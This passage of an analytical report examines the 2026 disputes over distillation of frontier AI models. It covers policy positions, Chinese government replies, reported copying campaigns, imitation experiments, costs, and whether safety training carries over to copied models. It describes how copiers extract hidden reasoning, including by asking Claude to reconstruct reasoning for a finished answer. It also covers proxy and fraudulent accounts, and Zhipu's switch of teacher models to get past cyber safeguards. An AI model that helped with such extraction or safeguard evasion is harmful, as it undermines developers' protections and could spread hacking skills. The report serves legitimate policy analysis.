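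Sokhansanj concludes that developers should control who can access their models, but that nobody should own what can be learned from the models' answers. The last premise of the argument is the most important politically. Frontier labs use open-source software and published research, train on what Sokhansanj calls "the commons of human knowledge", and improve their models with data from users. Lawful distillation gives smaller developers a way to compete with companies that have far more computing power and user data. A right to forbid it would strengthen the largest companies, whatever its effect on Chinese labs.

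Sokhansanj and CNAS both want developers to find fraudulent accounts, and both want the government to remove the antitrust worries that discourage rivals from sharing information. Sokhansanj allows that sanctions might be useful as punishment or foreign policy, but doubts that they would stop much distillation. The two disagree mainly about measures that go beyond fraud, such as treating distillation itself as the theft of trade secrets.

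Sokhansanj concedes that the case would be different if copiers could obtain full private reasoning or word probabilities, but finds no evidence that they do. This is shakier than the essay's other factual claims, because Anthropic had already reported that Moonshot tried to extract and reconstruct Claude's reasoning traces. The attempt may have failed, and even a successful reconstruction would not be the original reasoning, but copiers clearly want more than ordinary answers.

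Nathan Lambert, who builds open models at the Allen Institute for AI, takes a similar position. In *The distillation panic*, published in his newsletter Interconnects, he objects to the phrase "distillation attacks" because it makes an ordinary technique sound criminal. He writes that most start-ups and research groups with fewer resources than xAI have very likely distilled Claude, GPT or Gemini to some extent. The companies' terms of service generally forbid customers from using their models' answers to build competing models, but the companies have seldom enforced those terms.

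It can also be hard to tell what counts as distillation. Lambert describes a developer who uses a GPT model to write training examples for a small program that turns PDFs into clean text. The developer then runs the program on a huge number of documents and trains a new language model on the results. GPT contributed to that model, but it would be odd to call the model a copy of GPT. Anyone writing a rule against distillation would need to decide how far down such a chain the rule applied.

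Lambert thinks some Chinese labs behave badly by getting around the intended use of an API to obtain reasoning that the developer meant to keep private. Lambert would call this jailbreaking or abuse, but fears that Congress will harm open models by trying to restrict distillation. No bill would ban open models outright, but vague legal risks could scare American universities and small companies away from Chinese ones, which currently have no close substitute. Lambert estimates that building replacements people actually use would take at least six months, and many researchers would have moved to closed systems by then. Meanwhile, the Chinese labs would probably keep copying.

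Lambert also relays a counterargument to the export-control case from the investor Kevin Xu. Xu argues that labs that depend on copying never learn the techniques they would need to take the lead, so cutting them off would give the United States a short-term advantage but might make its competitors stronger in the long run.

Businesses that use or supply open models have their own reasons to worry. In July 2026 Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM and 21 other companies urged Congress not to restrict open models prematurely, according to genaiassembling's *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*. Microsoft also helped to found the Frontier Model Forum, so the camps overlap. The venture capital firm Sequoia Capital points out an odd result of the current rules in *America's Open-Model Paradox*. A Western developer can lawfully train on the outputs of a Chinese open model but not on those of GPT or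 Claude. If the Chinese model itself learned from Claude, American developers can get an American model's abilities through a Chinese one.

### Musk's testimony and the charge of double standards

The best-known evidence that distillation is ordinary came from Elon Musk's testimony in a California courtroom on 30 April 2026, in his lawsuit accusing OpenAI of betraying its non-profit mission. An OpenAI lawyer asked whether Musk's company xAI had ever distilled OpenAI's technology, and Musk replied, "Generally AI companies distill other AI companies." When the lawyer asked if that was a yes, Musk said, "Partly." Semafor's *Elon Musk admits xAI distilled OpenAI models* (2026) called this perhaps the biggest revelation of the trial so far. TechRound reports that Musk later told the court that using other AIs to validate one's own is standard practice.

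Musk's admission about xAI is credible because it was awkward for him to make. His claim about everyone else deserves more caution, since he had an obvious reason to present xAI's conduct as normal. Validating a model against others is also a broader idea than training on their answers, and may mean little more than comparing results. Still, xAI is on both sides of the dispute, since US agencies counted it among the victims in a September advisory about Chinese copying, according to Citizen Digital's *China says US accusations of AI theft are 'groundless'*.

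The broader charge is that the labs themselves do what they object to. *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes a notably sceptical reaction when Anthropic accused three Chinese labs of copying it in February. Five months earlier, Anthropic had agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over books it had allegedly downloaded from pirate libraries, and it also faced a case over scraping Reddit.

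The book case closely resembles Anthropic's own complaint. As Lichtenberg describes it, the authors objected that Anthropic had downloaded pirated books when it could have bought and scanned them. Anthropic objects that Chinese labs used fake accounts. Someone who thinks learning should be free but that people should obtain their material honestly would object to both practices. This is more or less Sokhansanj's position. Anthropic can hold it too, but it would have to admit that it may once have fallen short.

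OpenAI's position is harder to defend. Fox Business' *OpenAI lays out key proposals for Trump admin AI Action Plan* reports that in 2025 the company asked the White House to apply America's fair-use approach to copyright in AI. That would give its models wide freedom to learn from other people's work, while its terms forbid customers to train competing models on its models' output. OpenAI could answer that a student model competes directly with its teacher, whereas a chatbot trained on a novel doesn't replace the novel, though many writers would dispute the claim about novels.

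Double standards mostly weaken the investment argument, which rests partly on the idea that the labs deserve a return on their work. They don't affect whether a copied model would help someone attack a power grid.

### The Chinese replies

The accused companies said little in the weeks after the accusations. Сизов (2026), in a Ukrainian article drawing on Bloomberg, reported on 20 July that they had not yet responded. Most of the public defence has come from the Chinese government.

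On 27 July, China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) gave the first direct response to the accusations about Moonshot's Kimi K3. It called them baseless and pointed out that Chinese models appear very soon after American ones and sometimes surpass them. It also said distillation was common in the industry and accused American companies of distilling Chinese models. CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026), a translation by a research centre at Georgetown University, remarks that the ministry flatly denies the accusations while claiming that everybody distils. The two claims aren't strictly inconsistent, but there is less reason to deny distillation if it is ordinary and harmless.

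By September, China's Ministry of Commerce was putting much more emphasis on defending distillation. The US agencies' advisory had named DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and others, and judged that they had acted "likely with Chinese government awareness" (Associated Press, 2026). The ministry again rejected the charge of "industrial-scale" copying. In its reply, translated in Sinocism's *Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory* (2026), it called distillation a neutral method by which models learn from one another, and said it helps developing countries share in the benefits of AI. It also accused Washington of using state power to protect a few companies' monopoly on computing.

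The ministry also attacked the geographic limits in American user agreements as unfair terms that dominant companies impose. This disagreement is deeper than the one between CNAS and Sokhansanj, who both assume that a developer may choose its customers. If Anthropic had no right to exclude Chinese companies, a Chinese lab that used a proxy to reach Claude would be evading an illegitimate barrier. But the lab would still have used false accounts, which the ministry didn't address in its statement.

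The accusation that American companies distil Chinese models is partly true. Lambert writes that Nvidia's latest Nemotron models come in large part from Chinese open-weight models. But the Chinese developers published those weights for others to use, whereas Anthropic doesn't offer Claude commercially in China. If permission is what matters, this example doesn't show a double standard.

Others have defended Kimi K3 on technical grounds. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*, reported that researchers saw a lack of evidence for the distillation claims. Science and Technology Daily's *Kimi K3 Distillation Claim Exposes U.S. Politicians' AI Blind Spot* (2026) points to the model's published design, which reportedly made scaling about 2.5 times as efficient as in Kimi K2. That is good evidence of original engineering, but a lab can invent a new architecture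 and still train it on another model's outputs. The ministry's point about release dates is more relevant. Lambert, in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, thinks Anthropic's Fable 5 came too late to have had much influence on K3 as a teacher. K3 could still have been trained on the outputs of older Claude models.

### The case against concealment

The remaining view is mainly about secrecy, especially hiding reasoning traces. It holds that an answer that helps a customer also helps train a student model, that copiers can often get what a developer hides or something nearly as good, and that honest users lose the most because they can't. Hiding reasoning may therefore not be worthwhile, even for someone who dislikes copying.

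Much of the support comes from people who want stricter controls. CNAS acknowledges that carefully written prompts can still get American models to reveal their hidden reasoning. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* notes that OpenAI accused DeepSeek of doing this before it released R1, when OpenAI's API did not show reasoning by default. If OpenAI was right, hiding the reasoning failed in the case that made distillation famous. Anthropic says DeepSeek also got around concealment by giving Claude a finished response and asking it to write out the reasoning that might have produced it. The result needn't match Claude's actual reasoning to be useful for training.

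Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, notes that copiers without an account can buy conversations from third parties, which developers find harder to stop than direct attacks. Developers have little control over where an answer goes once a customer has it.

Replacing traces with summaries may not protect developers much either. Kopiczko and colleagues trained a student model that learned at least as well from short summaries as from full traces, so a developer that shows good summaries may still give copiers most of what they wanted. Weaker students may need the full traces.

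The harm to users from hidden traces is easiest to see when a model makes a mistake. A customer who got 26.7 for the function problem could spot the faulty step in a trace, but without one has only a wrong number and perhaps a confident summary. Researchers trying to measure how often models reach right answers by bad methods have the same difficulty across thousands of questions.

None of the people or organisations behind these points concludes that developers should stop hiding reasoning. CNAS and the Frontier Model Forum want stronger defences, and Lambert thinks developers are entitled to keep private what they never meant to reveal. Lambert also makes the most serious argument against stopping, which is that copied data would be very hard to train on without the reasoning text. If so, hiding the reasoning does hold copiers back, and developers should respond to the leaks by improving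 security rather than by giving up on hiding it.

But Lambert also observes that developers of open reasoning models have struggled to use the strongest models as teachers, and that a smaller model often teaches better. Reinforcement learning also accounts for a growing share of a model's final performance, so the copied examples matter less than they did. On this account, a frontier lab could completely hide its best model's reasoning and still barely slow a competitor that had a decent open model to learn from.

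A developer that accepted the case against concealment could still ban fraudulent accounts. It would show more of its models' reasoning and rely on its lead time, computing capacity and customer relationships for profit. The worked example on lead time suggests that a developer should give up only a little profit for a restriction that barely delays a copy. The example leaves out researchers who never pay for the product, and counting them would further strengthen the case for openness.

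### Where the three views part

Several of the disagreements are about facts, and evidence could shift them.

| Observation | What it would change |
|---|---|
| Chinese labs fall well behind after losing access to American models | Strengthens the export-control and investment arguments |
| They keep pace, or build better training methods of their own | Weakens both arguments, and supports Xu's claim that copying was holding them back |
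| A copied model gives serious help with weapons or hacking that existing open models do not | Gives Sokhansanj a reason to accept stronger measures |
| Developers can reliably tell copiers from customers | Favours targeting access, since honest users need not suffer |
| Students learn nearly as much without reasoning traces | Favours showing the traces |
| Hiding traces delays capable copies by many months | Favours hiding them, at least for the strongest models |

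Sokhansanj is unusually explicit about what evidence could justify stronger measures than the essay now supports. The essay asks the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, to study whether distillation improves dangerous abilities, whether safeguards survive it, whether existing open models already offer the same help, and which kinds of access matter most. CNAS also wants controlled experiments, but to make the evidence more precise, not as a condition for acting.

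Whether developers can tell copiers from customers may matter most for how they respond. Sokhansanj's approach works only if developers can find the fraudulent accounts. But CNAS thinks proxy resellers can mix copying into ordinary traffic so well that developers can't reliably separate the two by behaviour. If that is right, protecting access alone won't stop much copying, and developers would have to restrict everybody or accept a fair amount of it.

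Even perfect evidence would not settle other disagreements. CNAS would rather act too early than let a rival military gain from American models, while Sokhansanj worries more that rules will stay in place after the fear that led to them has passed. People also disagree about whether it is bad for competitors to catch up. If copying brings a Chinese lab within a few months of Anthropic, CNAS sees a weaker American position, while a start-up that wants cheap open models sees a better supplier. The start-up might change its mind if the model turned out to be dangerous, but it has no reason to object to Anthropic earning less.

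## How much capability rivals gain from copied outputs

The more a rival's model learns from a frontier model's answers, the closer copying can bring the rival to the frontier lab. Developers can count the suspicious queries they detect, but they can't see what a rival does with the answers. The public evidence therefore consists of counts from American companies, accusations from US agencies, and experiments on models much smaller than the ones in dispute.

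### The campaigns that developers have reported

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese labs of making over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax made over 13 million of them, mostly to collect examples of Claude writing software and using tools. Moonshot made over 3.4 million on a wider range of tasks, including data analysis, computer vision and operating a computer. DeepSeek made just over 150,000, which covered reasoning problems, grading against rubrics, and rewriting answers on politically sensitive subjects to satisfy Chinese censors.

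Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training on Claude's outputs. When Anthropic released a new version of Claude, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that version within 24 hours. MiniMax evidently thought the new version was better to copy from, but the switch doesn't show how much MiniMax's own model improved.

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described a smaller campaign the same month. Someone had sent Gemini over 100,000 prompts, including an instruction to reason in the same language as the user's question. Google inferred from the breadth of the questions that the sender wanted to reproduce Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English. It said it had recognised the campaign in real time and protected the reasoning traces. Google didn't name the sender, but it attributed such attempts in general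 to companies and researchers around the world.

The numbers grew quickly after that. In its June letter about Alibaba, Anthropic counted more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June, according to Reuters. In September, Anthropic reported further campaigns by seven labs. Each daily average below is the total divided by the length of the period.

| Lab | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day | What the lab did |
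|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million | 1.6 million | Collected reasoning to fine-tune its Qwen models |
| Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million | 250,000 | Forwarded its own customers' requests to Claude and saved some of the answers |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million | 860,000 | Forwarded customers' requests and extracted reasoning |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million | 200,000 | Extracted and cleaned reasoning, graded answers |
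| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 | 20,000 | Replayed its own users' conversations through Claude |
| SenseTime | no count | no count | | Bought transcripts from data vendors |
| MiniMax | no count | no count | | Ran a proxy service through a shell company |

These totals are a poor guide to how much training data each lab obtained. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to have Claude clean up material it had already collected, so it gained far fewer than 3.4 million separate training examples. Alibaba used Claude partly for engineering work, such as building training environments for its models. Some of Alibaba's accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, which makes it harder to tell which lab collected what.

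The counts can also be too low. SenseTime bought transcripts of other people's conversations, so Anthropic had no suspicious queries from SenseTime to count. Anthropic also can't see what a lab takes from GPT or Gemini.

Anthropic says it found "significant uplift" in its own research on distillation, using fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. This is the most relevant evidence anyone has mentioned, because Anthropic can train student models on real Claude outputs, including reasoning that outsiders can't easily get. But it didn't publish scores or describe the student models, so outsiders can't judge how large the gain was.

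### Whether distillation is the core of Chinese development

US agencies have made stronger claims than Anthropic. In a joint advisory in September, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (Zhipu's name outside China) of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024. The agencies called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of these companies' strategy.

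The agencies infer this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, but cheap queries can be worth making even for a modest gain. Billions of tokens is also a normal amount for one stage of training. Lambert, in Interconnects, puts the fine-tuning dataset for Olmo 3, an open model he helped build, at 20 billion tokens. DeepSeek pretrained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens. A token of fine-tuning data usually changes a model's behaviour much more than a token of pretraining data, so billions of copied tokens could still matter a lot, but the total alone isn't evidence that they were the core of a model's training.

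The advisory is more specific about which American models were distilled to train which Chinese ones, but some of those claims conflict with the models' release dates. The agencies list twelve models that DeepSeek supposedly distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, months before that period ended.

| Model on the agencies' list | Release | Could it have taught the original R1? |
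|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Yes |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | Yes |
| Claude 3.7 | February 2025 | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash previews | Spring 2025 | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | No |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | No |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 | No |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | No |

The two remaining entries, "GPT-4 Mini" and "GPT-4 Nano", aren't names that OpenAI used. The agencies may mean small versions of GPT-4.1, which came out in April 2025.

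The agencies may have meant later versions of R1 and V3, since DeepSeek kept using those names for updated models, including a new R1 in May 2025 and V3.1 that August. Newer teacher models could have contributed to those versions. But Opus 4.1, GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5 came out after mid-2025, so either the list or the period would still be wrong. Most of the list would also have no bearing on the R1 that alarmed Washington in January 2025. The agencies may have combined a list of models that DeepSeek had queried at some point with a claim about the models it trained.

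Moonshot's list also includes one Google model twice, as Nano Banana and as Gemini 2.5 Flash-Image. Another entry is gpt-oss-20b, a small model whose weights OpenAI published in August 2025 under the Apache 2.0 licence. That licence lets anyone use, change and sell the model, and doesn't forbid training a competitor on its answers. Moonshot could have downloaded gpt-oss-20b and run it on its own computers without using fake accounts or breaking any terms. Training on its answers isn't unauthorised distillation, so the model shouldn't be on a list of stolen capabilities.

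The agencies claim that Moonshot used "significant" data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. According to Shen, Moonshot employee Randy Xian replied that Fable became public on 1 July and K3 came out on 15 July, and joked that training a frontier model in 15 days must be a world record. This timing doesn't rule out the claim, because a lab could add Fable's answers in a last round of fine-tuning, which takes days. Fable had also been available earlier, since eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* dates a restriction on it to 12 June. The 1 July date may refer to its return.

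Anthropic's own account is a bigger problem for the agencies. In September, Anthropic wrote that only one of the distillation cases in its report involved Fable, and Zhipu was the only lab it described as targeting Fable. It said Moonshot forwarded customer requests overwhelmingly to Opus. The agencies may have evidence that Anthropic lacks, but they haven't published any.

Anthropic detected many of the campaigns itself, so these problems are no reason to doubt that the campaigns happened. But they do make the advisory an unreliable source for how much a particular Chinese model gained from a particular American one.

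Chinese documents show a more ordinary use of American models, as a convenient source of data for particular skills. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) is based on a review of more than 300 academic papers, patents, company disclosures and government records. In one 2024 project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had another OpenAI model translate them, and built 10,750 training examples for a Qwen model with 72 billion weights. In 2025, Alibaba researchers used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write material in languages other than Chinese. In 2026, a team from Shanghai Jiao Tong and the delivery company Meituan used GPT-4o's plans to train a small model to coordinate other AI agents. The researchers on the 2024 project warned that relying too much on distillation would leave developers waiting for someone else's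 breakthroughs.

A US official told Reuters that Washington sees industrial-scale distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work disagreed and described it as one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

Changes in the gap between Chinese and American models don't settle how much distillation helps. SCSP tracks the gap with an Epoch AI index that combines more than 50 benchmarks. The best Chinese model trailed the best American one by about 26 points in September 2023 and by about 3 in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1. The gap then grew to about 9 points by November 2025, while, the agencies say, several Chinese labs were distilling heavily. A later comparison puts Fable 5 at 163 and Kimi K3 at 158. If distillation were driving the gap, its widening in 2025 would need another explanation,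 such as a burst of progress in American labs. But copying could have contributed to the earlier narrowing. According to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns*, Microsoft researchers had seen people with apparent links to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's API in 2024.

Chinese labs also benefit from the United States in ways other than copying answers. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) list smuggled chips, purchased training environments, espionage, returning researchers and the everyday use of American models for research in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*. According to Just Security, a senior US official has said that DeepSeek trained its latest model on smuggled Nvidia chips. If a lab has both the chips and the copied answers, its benchmark scores don't show which helped more.

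### What imitation experiments found

Controlled experiments can isolate the effect of copied data, at least in small models. The modern line of research began in March 2023 with Alpaca, a Stanford University project. The researchers spent less than $500 to have an OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, write 52,000 examples of instructions and good responses. They then spent less than $100 fine-tuning Meta's LLaMA model with 7 billion weights on the examples. In a blind comparison on a range of instructions, evaluators preferred Alpaca's response 90 times and text-davinci-003's 89 times, which made it seem that anyone could copy a leading model for $600.

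For *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) trained open models of up to 13 billion parameters on varying amounts of ChatGPT's output. Human raters judged most of the imitation models' answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better. On tests of factual knowledge, coding and problem solving, however, the models barely improved unless the copied data covered the task. They had learned ChatGPT's confident, well-organised style, and raters often missed their factual errors. Starting with a larger base model helped much more than adding copied data.

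The paper also found that narrow copying worked. A student model trained on ChatGPT's answers to one kind of factual question improved at that kind of question. The Chinese labs seem to be doing something closer to this when they ask for thousands of coding or tool-use examples, so the paper's title describes general imitation better than it does a targeted campaign.

Reasoning models made copying look more powerful again. In early 2025, researchers at Stanford and elsewhere built a model called s1 by fine-tuning a Qwen model with 32 billion weights on just 1,000 questions paired with reasoning traces from a Google model. Its score on a 2024 mathematics contest rose from 26.7% to 50.0%, and to 56.7% when the researchers also made it reason for longer. The training took less than half an hour on 16 powerful chips.

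A thousand worked solutions can't teach a model much mathematics. Qwen must already have learned most of what it needed in its earlier training, and it learned from the traces how to use that knowledge in long, self-correcting solutions. The s1 result is therefore strong evidence that a good student model needs very little data, though it gives little evidence that the teacher model's knowledge moved into the student.

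When DeepSeek released R1, it ran a bigger experiment of this kind, fine-tuning Qwen and Llama models of various sizes on about 800,000 samples, most of them reasoning traces from R1. The fine-tuned model with 32 billion weights scored 72.6% on the same contest, while R1 scored 79.8%. DeepSeek also gave a model of that size large-scale reinforcement learning without R1's traces, and it scored only 47.0%. In this comparison, training a small model on a stronger model's outputs took less compute than reinforcement learning and produced a better result.

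Before R1, DeepSeek built R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning directly to V3's pretrained base, with no worked solutions from any teacher. Its contest score rose from 15.6% to about 71% during this training, which is evidence against the view that R1's reasoning came mainly from OpenAI.

DeepSeek's experiment isn't perfectly clean. The company later acknowledged that the web pages in V3's pretraining data contained many answers from OpenAI's models, though it said it hadn't collected them on purpose. The base model may therefore have learned something from GPT before reinforcement learning began, even if nobody at DeepSeek ever queried OpenAI's API. Any lab that trains on the public internet now has the same problem.

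### What the student brings to the lesson

More recent studies help separate the effect of the copied data from the student model's own abilities. In *The Distillation Game* (2026), researchers trained a Llama model with 3 billion weights on traces from three commercial models. They tested it on school word problems (GSM8K) and harder competition problems (MATH).

| Training data | GSM8K | MATH |
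|---|---|---|
| None | 0.76% | 1.01% |
| Questions and answers only | 3.43% | 11.25% |
| Gemini 3 Flash traces | 51.75% | 12.09% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 traces | 53.57% | 16.33% |
| GPT-5.4 mini traces | 54.78% | 14.83% |

The traces helped the student greatly on easy problems, but on hard ones they added only 1 to 5 percentage points over training on bare questions and answers. Even the large gain on GSM8K may exaggerate what the teachers taught. The untrained model scored below 1%, which suggests that it didn't know how to set out an answer rather than that it couldn't do arithmetic. Meta's own fine-tuned version of the model scores about 78% on GSM8K and 48% on MATH, although the test conditions differ. The traces probably brought out ability the model already had, and less of it than Meta's training did.

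Researchers disagree about whether distillation or reinforcement learning improves a model more. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that reinforcement learning raised base models' reasoning accuracy more than distillation did, both for models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters and for one with 32 billion. DeepSeek had found the opposite at 32 billion, most likely because it trained its student on a very large set of traces from a very strong teacher, and because reinforcement learning methods improved after R1 came out. Another 32-billion-parameter model in the 2026 study did poorly after reinforcement learning, possibly because its practice problems were too easy. Neither method is better in general, and a lab that is good at reinforcement learning has less to gain from copying another model's outputs.

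In practice labs use both copied outputs and reinforcement learning, usually one after the other. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), by a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, describes copied data as a way to get reinforcement learning started. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that a model already produces some of the time, so if a model never solves a certain kind of problem, there is nothing to reward. Training on a teacher model's solutions gets the success rate above zero, and the model then improves through its own attempts.

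A lab can get started without copying another model's outputs. It can have its own model try each problem many times, fine-tune it on the occasional correct solutions, and repeat, though this wastes computing power. The Zyphra researcher thinks the main bottlenecks come later, in building varied practice environments, writing graders that the model can't fool, and running the whole system efficiently. Copied reasoning doesn't help much with these. But Claude can help write the environments and graders, and Anthropic says Alibaba and Zhipu used it this way. This is more like hiring a good engineer than copying a model's answers, and a lab could gain a lot from it without training on any reasoning traces.

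How much a lab gains from a teacher model also varies by subject. Lambert thinks a lab gains most when it enters a field where it has little data of its own, and gives the example of a research-level physics benchmark on which American labs are far ahead. A lab could collect solutions from a frontier model, fine-tune on them first, and then begin its own training. In a field where good open models already exist, it could use one of those instead.

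The experiments best fit a middle view, in which copying can quickly give a capable student model a skill it nearly had and save a lab months of work in an unfamiliar area. There is much less evidence that copying can supply the broad knowledge and ability that come from pretraining. But the largest students in these studies had about 70 billion weights, and none of the studies tested a model the size of Kimi K3.

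### What the copied text costs

Part of the appeal of distillation is that text from a frontier model is cheap. Suppose the 16 million exchanges in Anthropic's February disclosure averaged 2,000 tokens of output each, and the labs paid $15 per million tokens, the list price for output from several of Anthropic's mid-range Sonnet models:

$$16{,}000{,}000 \times 2{,}000 \times \frac{\$15}{1{,}000{,}000} = \$480{,}000$$

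The length of an exchange is the weakest assumption. Lambert estimated in Interconnects that each one runs 10,000 to 25,000 tokens, since software and tool-use tasks produce long outputs. At the same price, the total would be $2.4 million to $6 million. Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would cost about $4.5 million at 2,000 tokens each and nearly $57 million at 25,000.

The estimate leaves out several expenses:

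- The labs also pay for input. An agent working on a long task may send the whole history of its work with each request.
- Opus, which most of the later campaigns targeted, costs more than Sonnet.
- Someone has to write the prompts, and Lambert calls good prompts often the hardest part to get.
- The lab must filter the answers, discard the failures, and then train its own model, including the reinforcement learning that follows.

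Some practices lower this cost. Anthropic says proxy services use stolen credit cards and API keys, and the NSA, CISA and FBI describe teams of developers sharing subscriptions bought in bulk. A lab that forwards its customers' requests to Claude also gets its prompts for free while charging those customers.

A lab that trains on copied outputs mainly saves the cost of human experts. American labs pay companies such as Scale, Surge and Mercor to have mathematicians, doctors and lawyers solve problems and write down their reasoning. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* calls this distilling from humans, and argues that Chinese labs could hire experts at home if they lost access to Claude. If an expert charged $50 for a worked solution (an invented figure), a million solutions would cost $50 million. Claude would write a million solutions of 2,000 tokens each for $30,000. So losing access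 would make the data slower and more expensive to produce, but the labs could still get it.

Buying answers also reduces the load on a lab's own chips, a point made in the export-control argument. Interconnects describes it as a way to turn money into computing power when a lab can't buy more chips. This benefit would remain even if Claude's answers were no better for training than an open model's. But it is limited in reinforcement learning, where the student model has to generate its own attempts, which take up most of the computing.

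NSA, CISA and FBI call DeepSeek's $5.6 million training cost for V3 misleading because it omits the cost of distilled data. But at list prices, even 16 million exchanges of 2,000 tokens each would add less than a tenth to that figure. It is misleading mainly because people took it for the cost of developing V3, when DeepSeek's technical report says it covers only the final training run and excludes earlier research and experiments. If the agencies mean that DeepSeek benefited from what OpenAI spent on building the teacher model, that is a reasonable complaint about free-riding, but training budgets don't include what another company spent on its own model.

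### Why DeepSeek appeared to copy so little

Anthropic's February count attributed by far the fewest exchanges to DeepSeek, one of China's strongest labs, and almost 90 times as many to MiniMax. If copying were the main source of capability, the labs' models should have ranked differently. Lambert wrote in Interconnects that DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges were a tiny fraction of what training needs, and he expected them to have a negligible effect on its next model. He guessed that a small team had collected them without most of the company knowing.

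At the rate Anthropic measured in July, DeepSeek made 150,000 exchanges with Claude roughly every four hours, and its average daily traffic was second only to Alibaba's. DeepSeek may have changed its approach after February, or Anthropic may have become better at detecting it. Either way, the February count is no longer good evidence that DeepSeek had little interest in Claude. But the July figures don't show that Claude made DeepSeek strong, because R1 came out a year and a half before that campaign.

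One explanation for the puzzle is that DeepSeek asked for something more valuable than answers. Some of its February requests had Claude act as a grader, and there is some evidence that a teacher's judgement helps. In *Distilled Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-training* (2026), researchers built a teacher's preferences into the reward. One student's average score rose from 44.45 to 56.02, about 3 points more than it gained from either reinforcement learning or distillation alone. However, the teacher was an open model and probably supplied its word probabilities, which are much more informative than Claude's written verdicts.

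Even if all 150,000 exchanges had been verdicts, they would have been too few for a long training run. A run of 1,000 steps, with the student making 16 attempts at each of 256 problems per step, would produce about 4.1 million attempts to grade. The exchanges would have covered about 37 of those steps. Lambert doubts that labs use the strongest models as graders during reinforcement learning at all, because it would cost too much and the grades are messy.

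DeepSeek could have gained more from the verdicts by training its own grader on them. A hundred thousand good examples might be enough, and the grader could then score millions of attempts without querying Claude again. Lambert thinks DeepSeek most likely made the requests to start off an internal model in this way or to run a small experiment. The requests would then be worth more than their number suggests, but nobody outside DeepSeek knows whether it built such a grader or how well one worked.

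One could also object that DeepSeek may have bought transcripts, which Anthropic's count leaves out. Anthropic says SenseTime bought some and thinks MiniMax set up its proxy service to harvest conversations, but it doesn't say DeepSeek bought any. The market for transcripts means that a low count doesn't prove a lab copied little, but it isn't evidence that DeepSeek bought them.

DeepSeek may have copied mainly from GPT, which would explain the small number of Claude exchanges. According to Just Security, OpenAI told Congress that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect outputs from OpenAI's models and had found ways around its access restrictions. OpenAI hasn't published a count, so nobody can add its total to Anthropic's.

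That explanation and DeepSeek's own engineering are both more convincing than the idea that 150,000 exchanges were unusually useful for training. R1-Zero is strong evidence for the engineering, since it learned to reason without worked solutions from another model. The evidence for large-scale copying from OpenAI is weaker because it consists of accusations without published data, though more than one company has made them and they began before R1 was famous.

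## Whether safety training survives distillation

Anthropic's warning about copied models became firmer during 2026. In February the company wrote that illicitly distilled models were "unlikely to retain" its safeguards, and in September that the safeguards "do not transfer" to them. It published no measurements with either statement. The security argument for restricting copying relies heavily on the claim that copies lose these safeguards, because a copy that refused everything Claude refuses would be much less useful to someone planning a cyberattack, though it would still cost Anthropic sales.

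A copy could be less safe than the original for several reasons. The copier never receives the external safeguards, and the answers it collects may contain no refusals. Training on harmless text can also weaken refusals the student model already had. Harmless-looking text might even carry some of the teacher's habits, which could make the student either safer or less safe. Only some of the evidence on these effects supports Anthropic's wording.

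### What the copier never collects

External safeguards don't pass to the student, but they can still affect it, because they limit which answers a copier can collect.

The best-documented example is Zhipu. According to Anthropic, Zhipu's researchers ran a campaign aimed at hacking skills before the company released GLM 5.3. They used public datasets of software vulnerabilities to build capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver has to break into a deliberately flawed system. They first tried to get solutions from Claude Fable, but Anthropic had strengthened Fable's cyber safeguards, and these interfered so much that Zhipu eventually gave up on it. Zhipu then collected solutions from another American lab's leading model and used Claude Opus 4.6 mainly to grade them. Anthropic says Zhipu's employees chose these two models expressly because they thought the safeguards were weaker.

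Fable's safeguards worked, but Zhipu needed only one capable teacher model whose safeguards didn't block its questions. Training on the solutions it collected would teach a student model how to break into systems but not when to refuse. Anthropic doesn't report how much GLM 5.3 gained from these solutions.

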